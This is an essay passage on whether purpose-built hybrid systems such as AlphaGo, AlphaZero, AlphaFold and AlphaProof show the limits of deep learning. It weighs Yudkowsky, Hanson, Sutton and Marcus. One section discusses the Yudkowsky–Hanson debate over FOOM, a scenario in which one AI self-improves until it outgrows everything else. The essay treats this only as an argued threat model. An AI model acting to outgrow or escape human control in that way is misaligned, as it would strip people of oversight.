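# Specialized AI systems and general models as evidence about the limits of deep learning

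## The barriers and the systems that broke them

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting the numbers inside them so that they make fewer errors on data or collect more reward. It underlies chat assistants, image generators and most of what people now call AI. Throughout its rise, people have claimed that it could not do certain things, or would not do them for a long time. A limit claim is a statement that deep learning, or some variety of it, cannot do a named task or lacks a named ability.

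Systems that include neural networks have since done several things that once looked far off. They have beaten the best human Go players, predicted the shapes of proteins to within about the width of an atom, and proved theorems from the hardest mathematics competition for school students. In each case, though, engineers designed the first successful system for that task, and the neural network was only one part of it. General-purpose chatbots at the time either could not do the task or did not yet exist. People who agree on the results can therefore still disagree about what they imply about deep learning.

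### Networks and training

A neural network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic using layers of units loosely modeled on brain cells. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight that sets the strength of that connection, combines the results and passes the total on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose early layers might detect edges and whose later layers might combine edges into faces. The network learns these features during training, without a programmer defining them. A training algorithm compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across a very large number of examples.

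The target can come from known answers. For example, a network that predicts protein shapes can train on proteins whose shapes scientists have already measured. When nobody knows the answers, designers can use reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts its weights to get more reward.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), is a clean example of the second kind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random weights and let it play against itself. Its network takes a board position and returns two things: a list **p** of probabilities, one for each move, and a single number v, its estimate of how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Once a game is over, the true result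 z is known, and training lowers this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

None of the three terms is specific to chess. The first is large when the forecast v was wrong. The second is large when the network gave little probability to the moves favored by a longer look ahead, which π summarizes. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

### Search and symbolic engines

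The "longer look ahead" is tree search, a procedure that tries sequences of moves or proof steps and compares where they lead. Each move might allow thirty replies, and each reply thirty more, so there are eventually too many branches for any computer to check. A good search therefore needs a way to choose which branches to skip.

Traditional chess engines use rules that experts wrote and tuned to decide which branches to skip. AlphaZero simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step it prefers moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. It then picks a move based on how often it tried each one. The network makes this search very selective. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand positions per second in chess, while Stockfish, the conventional engine it played, searched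 70 million.

The designers programmed the search procedure and the rules of chess it consults, so the system does not learn them. Rules, representations and algorithms that designers supply are built-in structure, and how much of it a system contains matters a good deal to the argument over what deserves credit for the system's success.

Another kind of built-in structure, used in mathematics, is the symbolic engine, a program that applies exact, hand-written rules to statements. In geometry, one such rule might be "if these two segments are equal and these three points lie on a line, then this point is a midpoint". The engine starts with the facts of a problem, applies every rule it can, adds the resulting facts, and repeats until it reaches the desired conclusion or finds no new facts. Every step is valid and the engine works fast, but it cannot add anything to the figure.

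That is a serious handicap, because many geometry proofs need an auxiliary construction, meaning an extra point, line or circle that the problem never mentions. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. The two halves then have matching sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. But one could add infinitely many other points, nearly all of them useless. AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind system, uses a neural network to choose the construction. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the symbolic engine runs until it is stuck, the network proposes one construction, and the engine tries again.

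A proof checker has the narrower job of verifying proofs that a mathematician or a program has written. Lean, the best-known one discussed here, combines a formal language for writing proofs with software that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean can help automate some routine steps, but its main value to a learning system is this strict checking.

Hybrid or neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with a hand-written symbolic part, such as a rule engine, a proof checker or a tree search. AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof all fit that description. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, fits it less well because most of its built-in knowledge is in the network's design and input data.

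### Specialists and general models

A specialist, or purpose-built system, has a design, training data or search procedure made for one task or a narrow family of tasks. A general model is trained on broad data and serves many unrelated purposes. The main example is the large language models behind chat assistants. These models first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and, more recently, to work through problems at length before answering.

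Some systems don't fit neatly into either definition. AlphaZero used one algorithm and one network design for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first demonstration that a game program could be "general *and* strong". But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and each copy could play only that game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, a successor to AlphaFold 2, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to many problems about molecules, which is a much weaker sense of "general" than the one that applies to a chatbot.

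### Four cases

Go was the classic game that hand-written programs could not master. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world chess champion using an evaluation formula that experts had tuned by hand. Nobody found a comparable formula for Go, and according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, decades of work had brought the best programs only to the level of human amateurs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's victory over a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away", though the abstract does not attribute this view to anyone. Machines had already been superhuman at chess for twenty years when AlphaZero beat a champion engine, and its novelty was that it had learned its evaluation for itself.

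The protein problem is older and matters more outside computer science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that around 100,000 structures had been measured, compared with billions of known sequences. Attempts to compute the shape from physics alone fell short. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had turned to statistical clues from evolution. For example, some pairs of amino acids tend to change together across related species because they touch in the folded protein.

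This field also had an unusually good test, a contest called CASP. Every two years, it gives competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not yet made public, so nobody can look up the answer. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 round and worked outside DeepMind, call the result an "astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Their judgment is stronger evidence than DeepMind's own account would be.

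The other two cases come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the best pre-university students face six problems worth seven points each. Researchers had been building theorem provers for geometry since 1959, and auxiliary constructions had been the obstacle throughout. The AlphaGeometry team assembled a test of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onward. The test left out geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry, which AlphaGeometry's formal language could not express, so it does not cover all of olympiad geometry.

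AlphaProof tackled problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics by writing proofs in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, say that even the most advanced earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest past IMO problems. DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 contest problems together with AlphaGeometry 2, an improved geometry system. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while student contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Two prominent mathematicians, one of them the chair of that year's problem selection committee, scored the solutions under the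 contest's rules.

| Task and system | Date | Result | Parts of the system | General language models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess: AlphaGo, AlphaZero | October 2015 and March 2016 (AlphaGo); December 2017 (AlphaZero) | Google DeepMind: AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1. Silver and colleagues: AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish | Network: rates moves and positions. Search: tree search. Rules: those of the game. Data: expert games and self-play (AlphaGo), self-play alone (AlphaZero) | No counterpart: the first GPT model dates from 2018 |
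| Protein structure: AlphaFold 2 | May–July 2020 | Jumper and colleagues: median backbone error of 0.96 ångström (a carbon atom is about 1.4 wide), against 2.8 for the next best entry | Network: predicts atom positions. Search: no tree search. Rules: geometry built into the network, physics-based final clean-up. Data: known structures, related sequences | No direct comparison: AlphaFold 2 competed against other structure-prediction methods |
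| Olympiad geometry: AlphaGeometry | January 2024 | Trinh and colleagues: 25 of 30 problems, against 10 for the previous best method | Network: language model that proposes constructions. Search: keeps the most promising proposals. Rules: symbolic engine. Data: 100 million machine-made theorems with proofs | GPT-4: 0 of 30 |
| Olympiad proofs: AlphaProof, with AlphaGeometry 2 | July 2024 | Hubert and colleagues: 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold | Network: proposes proof steps, estimates difficulty. Search: tree search. Rules: Lean. Data: code and mathematical text, human-written proofs, about 80 million formal problems | Google DeepMind tried a Gemini-based system on the same problems but gave no score |

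The geometry row has the sharpest contrast between a specialist and a general model, but the two worked under different conditions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had to write complete proofs in ordinary language. AlphaGeometry received each problem in a formal translation and used an engine that cannot make logical errors for every deduction. The comparison is therefore between a language model alone and one supported by other software. However, Trinh and colleagues point out that GPT-4 might have been trained on published solutions, which would have been an advantage, and it still solved none of the problems.

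By 2024, general models could also be components of a specialized system, as they were in AlphaProof. A version of Google's Gemini turned about a million ordinary-language problems into the formal ones that AlphaProof trained on. For the contest problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones.

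### Two questions

Does a specialist's success refute a claim about deep learning in general? People give three main answers:

- If someone said that neural networks could not do a task, and a system built on neural networks then did it, the claim was false, whatever else the system contained.
- The credit belongs to the combination of network and symbolic machinery, so these successes leave claims about neural networks on their own standing and may even support them.
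- A system that does one thing superbly tells us little about general ability, because its designers and its training data have already done much of the adapting that a general intelligence would have to do for itself.

The choice between the first two depends partly on what the network contributed. Researchers can measure that with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and records how far performance drops. The third raises the question of whether skill at a task was ever good evidence of the ability people associated with it, and no ablation can settle that.

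The other question is whether general models later matched the specialists. A general model matches a specialist when it reaches the same result on the same task under comparable conditions, and a fair comparison states which tools it used and what training it had for that task. Olympiad mathematics shows how quickly the answer can change. Hubert and colleagues, in a November 2025 article, still describe the IMO as out of reach for language models. That was true in 2024, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a version of Gemini called Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model both solved IMO problems at gold-medal level in 2025. The report describes both as "specialised for mathematical problem-solving", so whether a general model had caught up by then depends on how much specialised training a model can have and still count as general.

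## The view that one success refutes the limit

The simplest reason to treat a specialized system's success as evidence about deep learning in general is that a single neural network that does a task refutes the claim that none can. This holds even if the network is useless for anything else, because it is still a neural network.

The argument is most convincing when the network did the part of the task that people had thought was hard. In Go, that part was telling a good position from a bad one, and AlphaGo learned to do it. Earlier programs also searched but never got past amateur level, which suggests that search alone doesn't explain the win.

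An existence proof refutes only the claim that someone made, and people can often retreat to a narrower one. A 2017 discussion of AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned from self-play alone, is an example. DeepMind announced the program that October, and readers debated its importance in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Zvi Mowshowitz expected the same method to work in chess with almost no changes. Another commenter, gjm, doubted it and suspected that the best chess program might use no neural network at all. In chess, a program can judge fairly well who is ahead by quickly counting the pieces, so a conventional engine can skip the slow network and look further ahead instead.

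In December, AlphaZero beat Stockfish. gjm called this impressive but pointed out that AlphaZero had run on much more powerful hardware. gjm roughly estimated that the same processing power would have raised Stockfish's Elo rating by about 240 points. A 240-point advantage predicts a score of about 80%, and AlphaZero had scored only 64%. The estimate was imprecise because it treated operations on very different chips as equal, but it left open the possibility that a network could play superb chess and still be a poor use of the hardware. Stockfish's later design undermined that narrower claim, since the engine now combines a neural network with its search, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), a reprint of a feature from the journal *Nature*.

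### A recipe that moved from task to task

A counterexample shows that one network performed one task. A broader conclusion about deep learning requires a reason to expect similar success on other tasks, and the successors of AlphaGo are the best such reason from this period.

The original AlphaGo learned from expert games and used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero combined the two networks, learned without expert games and played better than any earlier version. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and shogi. Its successor, MuZero, also learned to play 57 Atari video games, as the writer Michael Nielsen recounts.

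AlphaGo got stronger when DeepMind removed its human knowledge of Go, which suggests that it hadn't owed its success to that knowledge. DeepMind had wanted this result. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described many AI successes as specialist systems that depended on enormous amounts of human expertise and data, and said that researchers had long hoped to avoid this dependence.

*Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post written just after AlphaZero appeared, stressed that a single heuristic, roughly "keep doing what has succeeded", was enough to master several complex games. When generalized to boards of any size, these games are PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The post suggested that researchers might even solve some other hard problems by adding an opponent to turn them into games, then running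 AlphaZero on them. However, AlphaZero mastered boards of fixed size, which doesn't show that the method would still play well as boards grew.

The method also needs much less computing than it once did. In the 2026 interview *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher describes KataGo, an open-source program from 2020 that cut the computing needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40.

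The argument's main weakness is that the tasks had a lot in common. According to Mowshowitz, Go was suitable because it has no hidden information or chance, its possible moves are known, and there is a clear winner. Chess and shogi share all of these features. He wondered whether self-play would still work in poker, where a player cannot see the opponent's cards. Moving from Go to chess is therefore decent evidence that the method would work in similar games, but much weaker evidence that it would work on tasks where nobody can define a win.

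### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, drew a much larger conclusion. He and the economist Robin Hanson had debated "FOOM" at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, live in 2011. FOOM is a scenario in which one AI improves itself so quickly that within weeks or hours it is far more capable than anything else in the world.

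Hanson thought AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge about each field and specialized components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought a system's basic design, which both men called its architecture, could matter more than all of this.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as clear evidence for his position. It reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play, with no handcrafted features and no human games to study. It did not draw on the standard openings and tactics that Go players had spent centuries developing and teaching to children. Yudkowsky argued that if accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent a simple system from racing ahead, it had not done so here. He added that DeepMind had not needed a whole market of suppliers, and that within about two years Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond the best humans.

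He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself. He answered that humans had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn to play Go well. This is a fair point, but the "three days" are a little misleading. One commenter put AlphaGo Zero's training at about 5 million games and guessed that a serious human player might play 44,000 in a lifetime. On those figures, the program had more than a hundred lifetimes of practice. A computer can get that much experience quickly only where it can simulate the task exactly and with little computation.

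Yudkowsky also said that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He argued that if even a general intelligence could make only slow, field-specific progress, a system without general intelligence should not have learned Go this quickly.

Much of this argument concerns sudden takeoff, which is a separate matter from the limits of deep learning. A takeoff requires one system to outgrow everyone else's, and a simple, powerful recipe doesn't guarantee that, because many companies could adopt it at once. Someone can therefore reject sudden takeoff entirely and still accept AlphaGo Zero as good evidence that a network can learn what experts used to supply. That evidence comes from its simple design and its training without human games, while DeepMind's lead over its rivals and the speed of the improvement mainly bear on takeoff. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, however, sees AlphaGo Zero as a hybrid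 with important parts built in.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a related argument from seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He says that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses much more computation eventually overtakes their programs. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed.

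His examples come from four fields. Deep Blue beat the chess champion with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play as an important addition. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that needed more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, early researchers looked for edges and simple shapes. Modern networks keep only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image.

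If Sutton is right, critics shouldn't put much weight on the purpose-built parts of a successful system, because later versions will probably do without them, as AlphaGo's successors did without expert games. But his essay contrasts general methods with human knowledge, not neural networks with symbolic programs. He counts both search and learning as general methods, and one of his main examples is Deep Blue, whose evaluation was not a neural network. The essay therefore only indirectly supports the idea that networks can succeed on their own.

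Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert, objects that Deep Blue contained a lot of human knowledge. It used roughly 8,000 features to evaluate positions, many of them based on expert analysis. One gave a rook extra credit when the pawn blocking its path had a chance to capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's designers said this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid. He guesses, without claiming to have evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers.

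Nielsen also complains that Sutton's claim about what is "ultimately" most effective gives no date. A claim about limits, such as "Deep learning will need built-in structure to do this in the next ten years", could therefore be true even if Sutton is right about the next fifty. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks Sutton's lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Rezende names protein folding as a field where combining human knowledge with machine learning produced rapid progress.

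Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that the lesson still holds and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Scientific American cites Stockfish and AlphaGeometry as evidence against this, since both get excellent results by combining a network with a symbolic part. They show that symbolic parts are useful now, but Sutton already accepts in his essay that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. A counterexample would be a task where the symbolic part stayed necessary however much computation the network had. It would be hard to find one that Sutton had to accept, because he could always say that the network needed more computation.

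### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Yudkowsky within days. He agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy's. He said that AI had often advanced quickly in narrow fields, but that average progress across all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level breadth might take centuries.

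He then placed AlphaGo Zero in a long line of simple, general tools. Computers sort lists far better than people do. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, makes superhuman predictions in many fields using little more than basic matrix calculations. Hanson praised AlphaGo Zero's developers for adding a new tool, and he expected people to find more. But the existing tools together had not come close to human-level ability, and he saw no reason to think that this was the last one needed, or nearly the last.

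Hanson's reason was that most useful software is complicated. Programmers have plenty of simple, powerful tools, but they still solve most problems by combining them in intricate ways, so managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. He argued that although architecture can matter a lot in a single tool, in a large system it matters much less than the mass of detail. He disagreed with the opposite view, that with enough good tools a few obvious combinations would handle nearly every job, but admitted that neither side could easily prove its case.

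The evidence to look for was therefore the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain is arguably one such system, and future AI systems might be others. Until they arrived, one could study the strongest and broadest systems available, but one could learn very little from a single capable system that relied mainly on one simple tool. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) records that big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could also change Hanson's mind.

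This is a strong reply to the argument for sudden takeoff but a much weaker one to the existence proof, because Hanson never disputes that a network learned to play Go. His comparison with sorting also seems too dismissive. A sorting program does only the job it was written to do, whereas AlphaZero's training method produced a strong player for each of three games. Linear regression is a closer comparison, since it also learns from data, but it can't learn anything as complex as the value of a Go position.

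### What later general models add

In 2017, no artificial system was strong and broad in the way Hanson meant. Large language models have since provided at least a partial test of his claim that such systems would have to be complicated.

Yudkowsky's side can point to the design of general models. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, returned to the comments on Yudkowsky's post after GPT-3 came out and said that much of the argument applied to GPT-3 too. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, had beaten more specialized algorithms without extra training for the tasks, and it had improved substantially just by getting bigger. He added that GPT-3 still fell short of the best systems on many individual tasks. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more than even he had argued for.

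*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review that scores the old debate, notes a fact that Hanson's side can point to: developers train systems like GPT-4 on a significant fraction of everything people have written. AlphaGo Zero did without this sort of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson had also expected hardware to matter a great deal, while Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. The review counts the importance of computing power clearly in Hanson's favor. It counts his early enthusiasm for Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a computer by hand, against him. It names no clear winner on simple designs, partly because it found no unambiguous prediction from Yudkowsky in the original debate.

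Where to look for the complexity remains in dispute. The design of a language model is fairly simple, but its trained weights contain a huge amount of detail. Hanson could say that this detail is the complexity he predicted, and that it came from human civilization. Yudkowsky could say that nobody had to put it in by hand. Yudkowsky's answer is more relevant to claims about the limits of deep learning, because those claims are about what a network can acquire through training. Language models therefore support the part of his 2017 argument that said a simple design could achieve a lot, but not the part that said human knowledge was dispensable.

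Sutton makes a similar distinction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), asked him whether language models were an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. When Patel pointed out that a language model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics was different because working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is like planning, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves.

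## The view that the credit belongs to hybrid systems

People who doubt that neural networks are enough can accept everything AlphaGo did, because its network guided a tree search that engineers had written by hand. They may even cite its success as evidence for their view, since the engineers evidently thought the network was not enough on its own.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, is the best-known defender of this view. He has argued for hybrid systems since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, and he applied the argument to DeepMind's game programs in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), about a month after AlphaZero appeared.

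### What DeepMind built into its Go programs

DeepMind had said that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. To say what a blank slate would be, Marcus wrote the abilities of any person or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate representations (the formats in which a system can hold information, such as a grid or a tree), k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a machine, "innate" means that the designers supplied it. Marcus doesn't specify f or say how to measure its inputs, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula, but it works well as a checklist. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a (perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward), so everything else would come from e.

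No learning system can start with nothing at all. Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so choosing one already commits a system to some ways of generalizing over others. The useful question is how much the designers put in. (He calls the AlphaGo family "AlphaStar", a name DeepMind later gave to an unrelated program that plays StarCraft.) His list for the Go programs includes:

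- **Tree search.** DeepMind's programmers supplied a version of the Monte Carlo tree search that nearly all Go programs had used for a decade.
- **Convolution.** This makes a shape that the network has learned in one corner of the board familiar in another.
- **The rules.** The program did not have to discover the rules by watching games.
- **The board.** It received the position in a ready-made format and never had to find the grid in an image.
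- **Symmetry.** A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and AlphaGo Zero used a special sampling procedure to exploit this. Chess lacks this symmetry, so DeepMind left the procedure out of AlphaZero's chess version. Marcus presumes that people made this choice using what they knew about the games.

Some of these matter more than others. DeepMind had openly said that the basic rules were built into the program. The symmetry procedure was unnecessary, because Silver and colleagues left it out of AlphaZero even for Go, and AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero. Marcus himself puts the most weight on the remaining two, tree search and convolution.

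To argue that the built-in parts made a difference, Marcus compared the Go programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games. That system received only the screen pixels, the score and the available joystick moves. It had no built-in rules, no representation designed for a particular game, no game-specific way of multiplying its training data and, most importantly for him, no tree search. If it couldn't have mastered Go, AlphaGo's extra structure deserves some of the credit.

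However, Marcus had no such result to cite. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed and not reported it, but his only reason was that the experiment would have been easy to run. Even a confirmed failure would not show which missing part caused it, because the two systems differed in at least four ways. Removing only the tree search from a Go program would be a much cleaner test.

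Marcus considered it indisputable that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He was less sure that adding the right structure would help AI in general, because he knew of no systematic search for built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem. He seems right to have been more confident in the first conclusion.

Marcus and other nativists, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, hold that to learn language, children need innate machinery for handling trees. A third conclusion, Marcus's claim that DeepMind's reliance on tree search is fresh evidence for this view, goes too far. A tree of possible moves has little in common with the tree structure of a sentence beyond its shape, and Marcus says in the same paper that people probably learn to look ahead in games.

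### Proteins and proofs

Marcus extends the argument to AlphaFold. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he called it "a neurosymbolic system" and noted that it had just won the Nobel Prize. He had given a reason in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, where he wrote that AlphaFold 2 got some of its power from carefully constructed, innate representations for molecular biology.

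In terms of Marcus's formula, this is a point about r and k. It shows that AlphaFold 2 had a lot built in, but not that it manipulated symbols. Convolution is also built in, and Marcus treats it as characteristic of deep learning. AlphaFold 2 is therefore better evidence that networks benefit from built-in structure than that they need to be combined with a symbolic system. The word "neurosymbolic" makes these two claims easy to confuse.

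AlphaGeometry fits the label better, and DeepMind described it as neuro-symbolic. When it and AlphaProof reached a silver-medal score in July 2024, Marcus responded within days in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. He counted both as hybrids, though he qualified the claim about AlphaProof with "as I understand it". The later article by Hubert and colleagues supports that claim.

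He also noticed that the symbolic software checked the network's proposals and helped produce reliable training data. Marcus had suggested both uses the year before in a paper with Doug Lenat, the founder of the common-sense project Cyc.

Marcus's main complaint was that people had translated the contest problems into formal language, which he called "a kind of cheat on the input". He thought a system that still needed human coders could not count as autonomous. That's fair, but it applies at least as much to the symbolic half as to the neural half, because the problems had to be translated for Lean and the geometry engine, which can't process ordinary language. The models that reached gold-medal level in 2025 without tools didn't need the problems translated.

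The 2024 result clearly refutes the idea that networks and symbolic systems can't be usefully combined. Marcus went further and said that there could be "no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability. A hybrid's success can't establish this, because it shows that one approach works without showing whether a network alone could have achieved the same result.

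### LeCun and Hinton

Marcus aimed his 2024 essay at Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and had both dismissed hybrid systems for years.

Marcus, who is not a neutral reporter, is the source for most of Hinton's remarks, which are about symbols in general, not AlphaProof. According to Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Hinton told a Stanford workshop in 2015 that believing in symbols was as wrong as believing in the luminiferous aether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. In 2018, he compared building hybrids to adding electricity to a gasoline engine instead of making an electric car. He said recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Marcus also quotes him telling *Technology Review* in 2020 that "Deep learning is going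 to be able to do everything."

A successful hybrid in 2024 doesn't contradict the engine comparison, which implies that hybrids are a transitional technology, much as Sutton thinks built-in knowledge is.

LeCun rejected the idea that networks need a specific mechanism for manipulating symbols, saying in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, "Absolutely not! I don't believe in this at all." His reason is that training requires nearly every part of a system to be differentiable. A tiny change to a weight must produce a tiny, calculable change in the output, which the algorithm uses to determine which way to adjust the weight. Logical rules aren't differentiable, because a rule either applies or it doesn't.

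Training a network through a set of rules is difficult when the rules aren't differentiable, but DeepMind's hybrids avoid this problem. AlphaZero's search isn't differentiable, and it doesn't need to be, because the network learns only from the search's results. AlphaGeometry's network similarly learned from finished proofs.

LeCun also told Communications of the ACM that researchers should find ways to get deep learning systems to reason, and added, "You can call this neurosymbolic if you want." That makes the disagreement much smaller than the insults suggest. In Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must manipulate symbols, and that the debate was over whether designers must build in this ability or a network can learn it.

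Marcus called this a monumental concession. In January 2026, he wrote in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that LeCun had joined a company that, in Marcus's words, "sounds like a neurosymbolic AI company".

### Language models that run code

By 2025, Marcus could also point to general models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 can write a Python program, run it and use the result. A Python program consists of exact instructions, so Marcus counts o3 as neurosymbolic whenever it does this. François Chollet, a machine learning researcher whom he quotes, says the same of any language model with a code interpreter, and of AlphaGo. Marcus considered this exactly the "putting programs inside" that Hinton had rejected.

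Marcus's main evidence came from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. A chart of its scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark, showed diminishing returns from extra computation when the model had no tools, and much higher scores when it had them. He admits that the units on the computation axis weren't clear. He also cites an Apple study in which language models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without writing code, and failed at eight disks. Another group then let models such as o3 use code and got much better results.

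These comparisons are more informative than a medal because they come closer to changing only the tools. They show that tools help current models a great deal, but they leave open whether a network could ever manage without them.

o3's use of code supports Marcus on the value of symbols, but it gives less support to the argument in his 2018 paper that designers must build in the right structure for each kind of problem. Engineers chose and wrote AlphaGo's look-ahead procedure, whereas when o3 solves a puzzle with code, the network chooses and writes the procedure and Python only carries it out. o3's designers have supplied a general tool and very little knowledge of the puzzle. However, Marcus says that merely attaching a code interpreter may not be enough for AGI, and that the code is often faulty when a problem is unfamiliar.

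In a November 2026 interview, Marcus accused companies of surrounding their models with conventional programming while letting the public think they had only made the models bigger. Engineers call this surrounding software a harness. It carries out the model's requests and controls what information the model receives. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) rejects the charge of concealment because OpenAI and Anthropic have published articles about harnesses.

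The column also gives scores that help divide the credit on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to memory features that Google had designed, so the surrounding software added 35 points. But with the minimal harness, the best score by any model rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, which Infobae attributes to the models alone. Most of the progress on this test therefore came from the network, although the harness still made a big difference at the end.

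Some built-in parts look more temporary than others. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, said that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, most of what remains is security, permissions and automatic checks. The deletions fit Hinton's prediction for parts that help a model reason, but rules that limit what a model can do may last. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to answer in an exact format, and the model scored 93% on OpenAI's own test. It reached 100% only after OpenAI added a programmed rule that made any other format impossible. More training might have narrowed that gap, but it could not have guaranteed the correct format.

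### What would count against the hybrid view

Marcus called the Go programs "a deeply structured hybrid" in January 2018, when DeepMind was presenting them as a triumph of pure learning, so he did not invent his classification to claim credit for the 2024 results. However, the category now includes too much.

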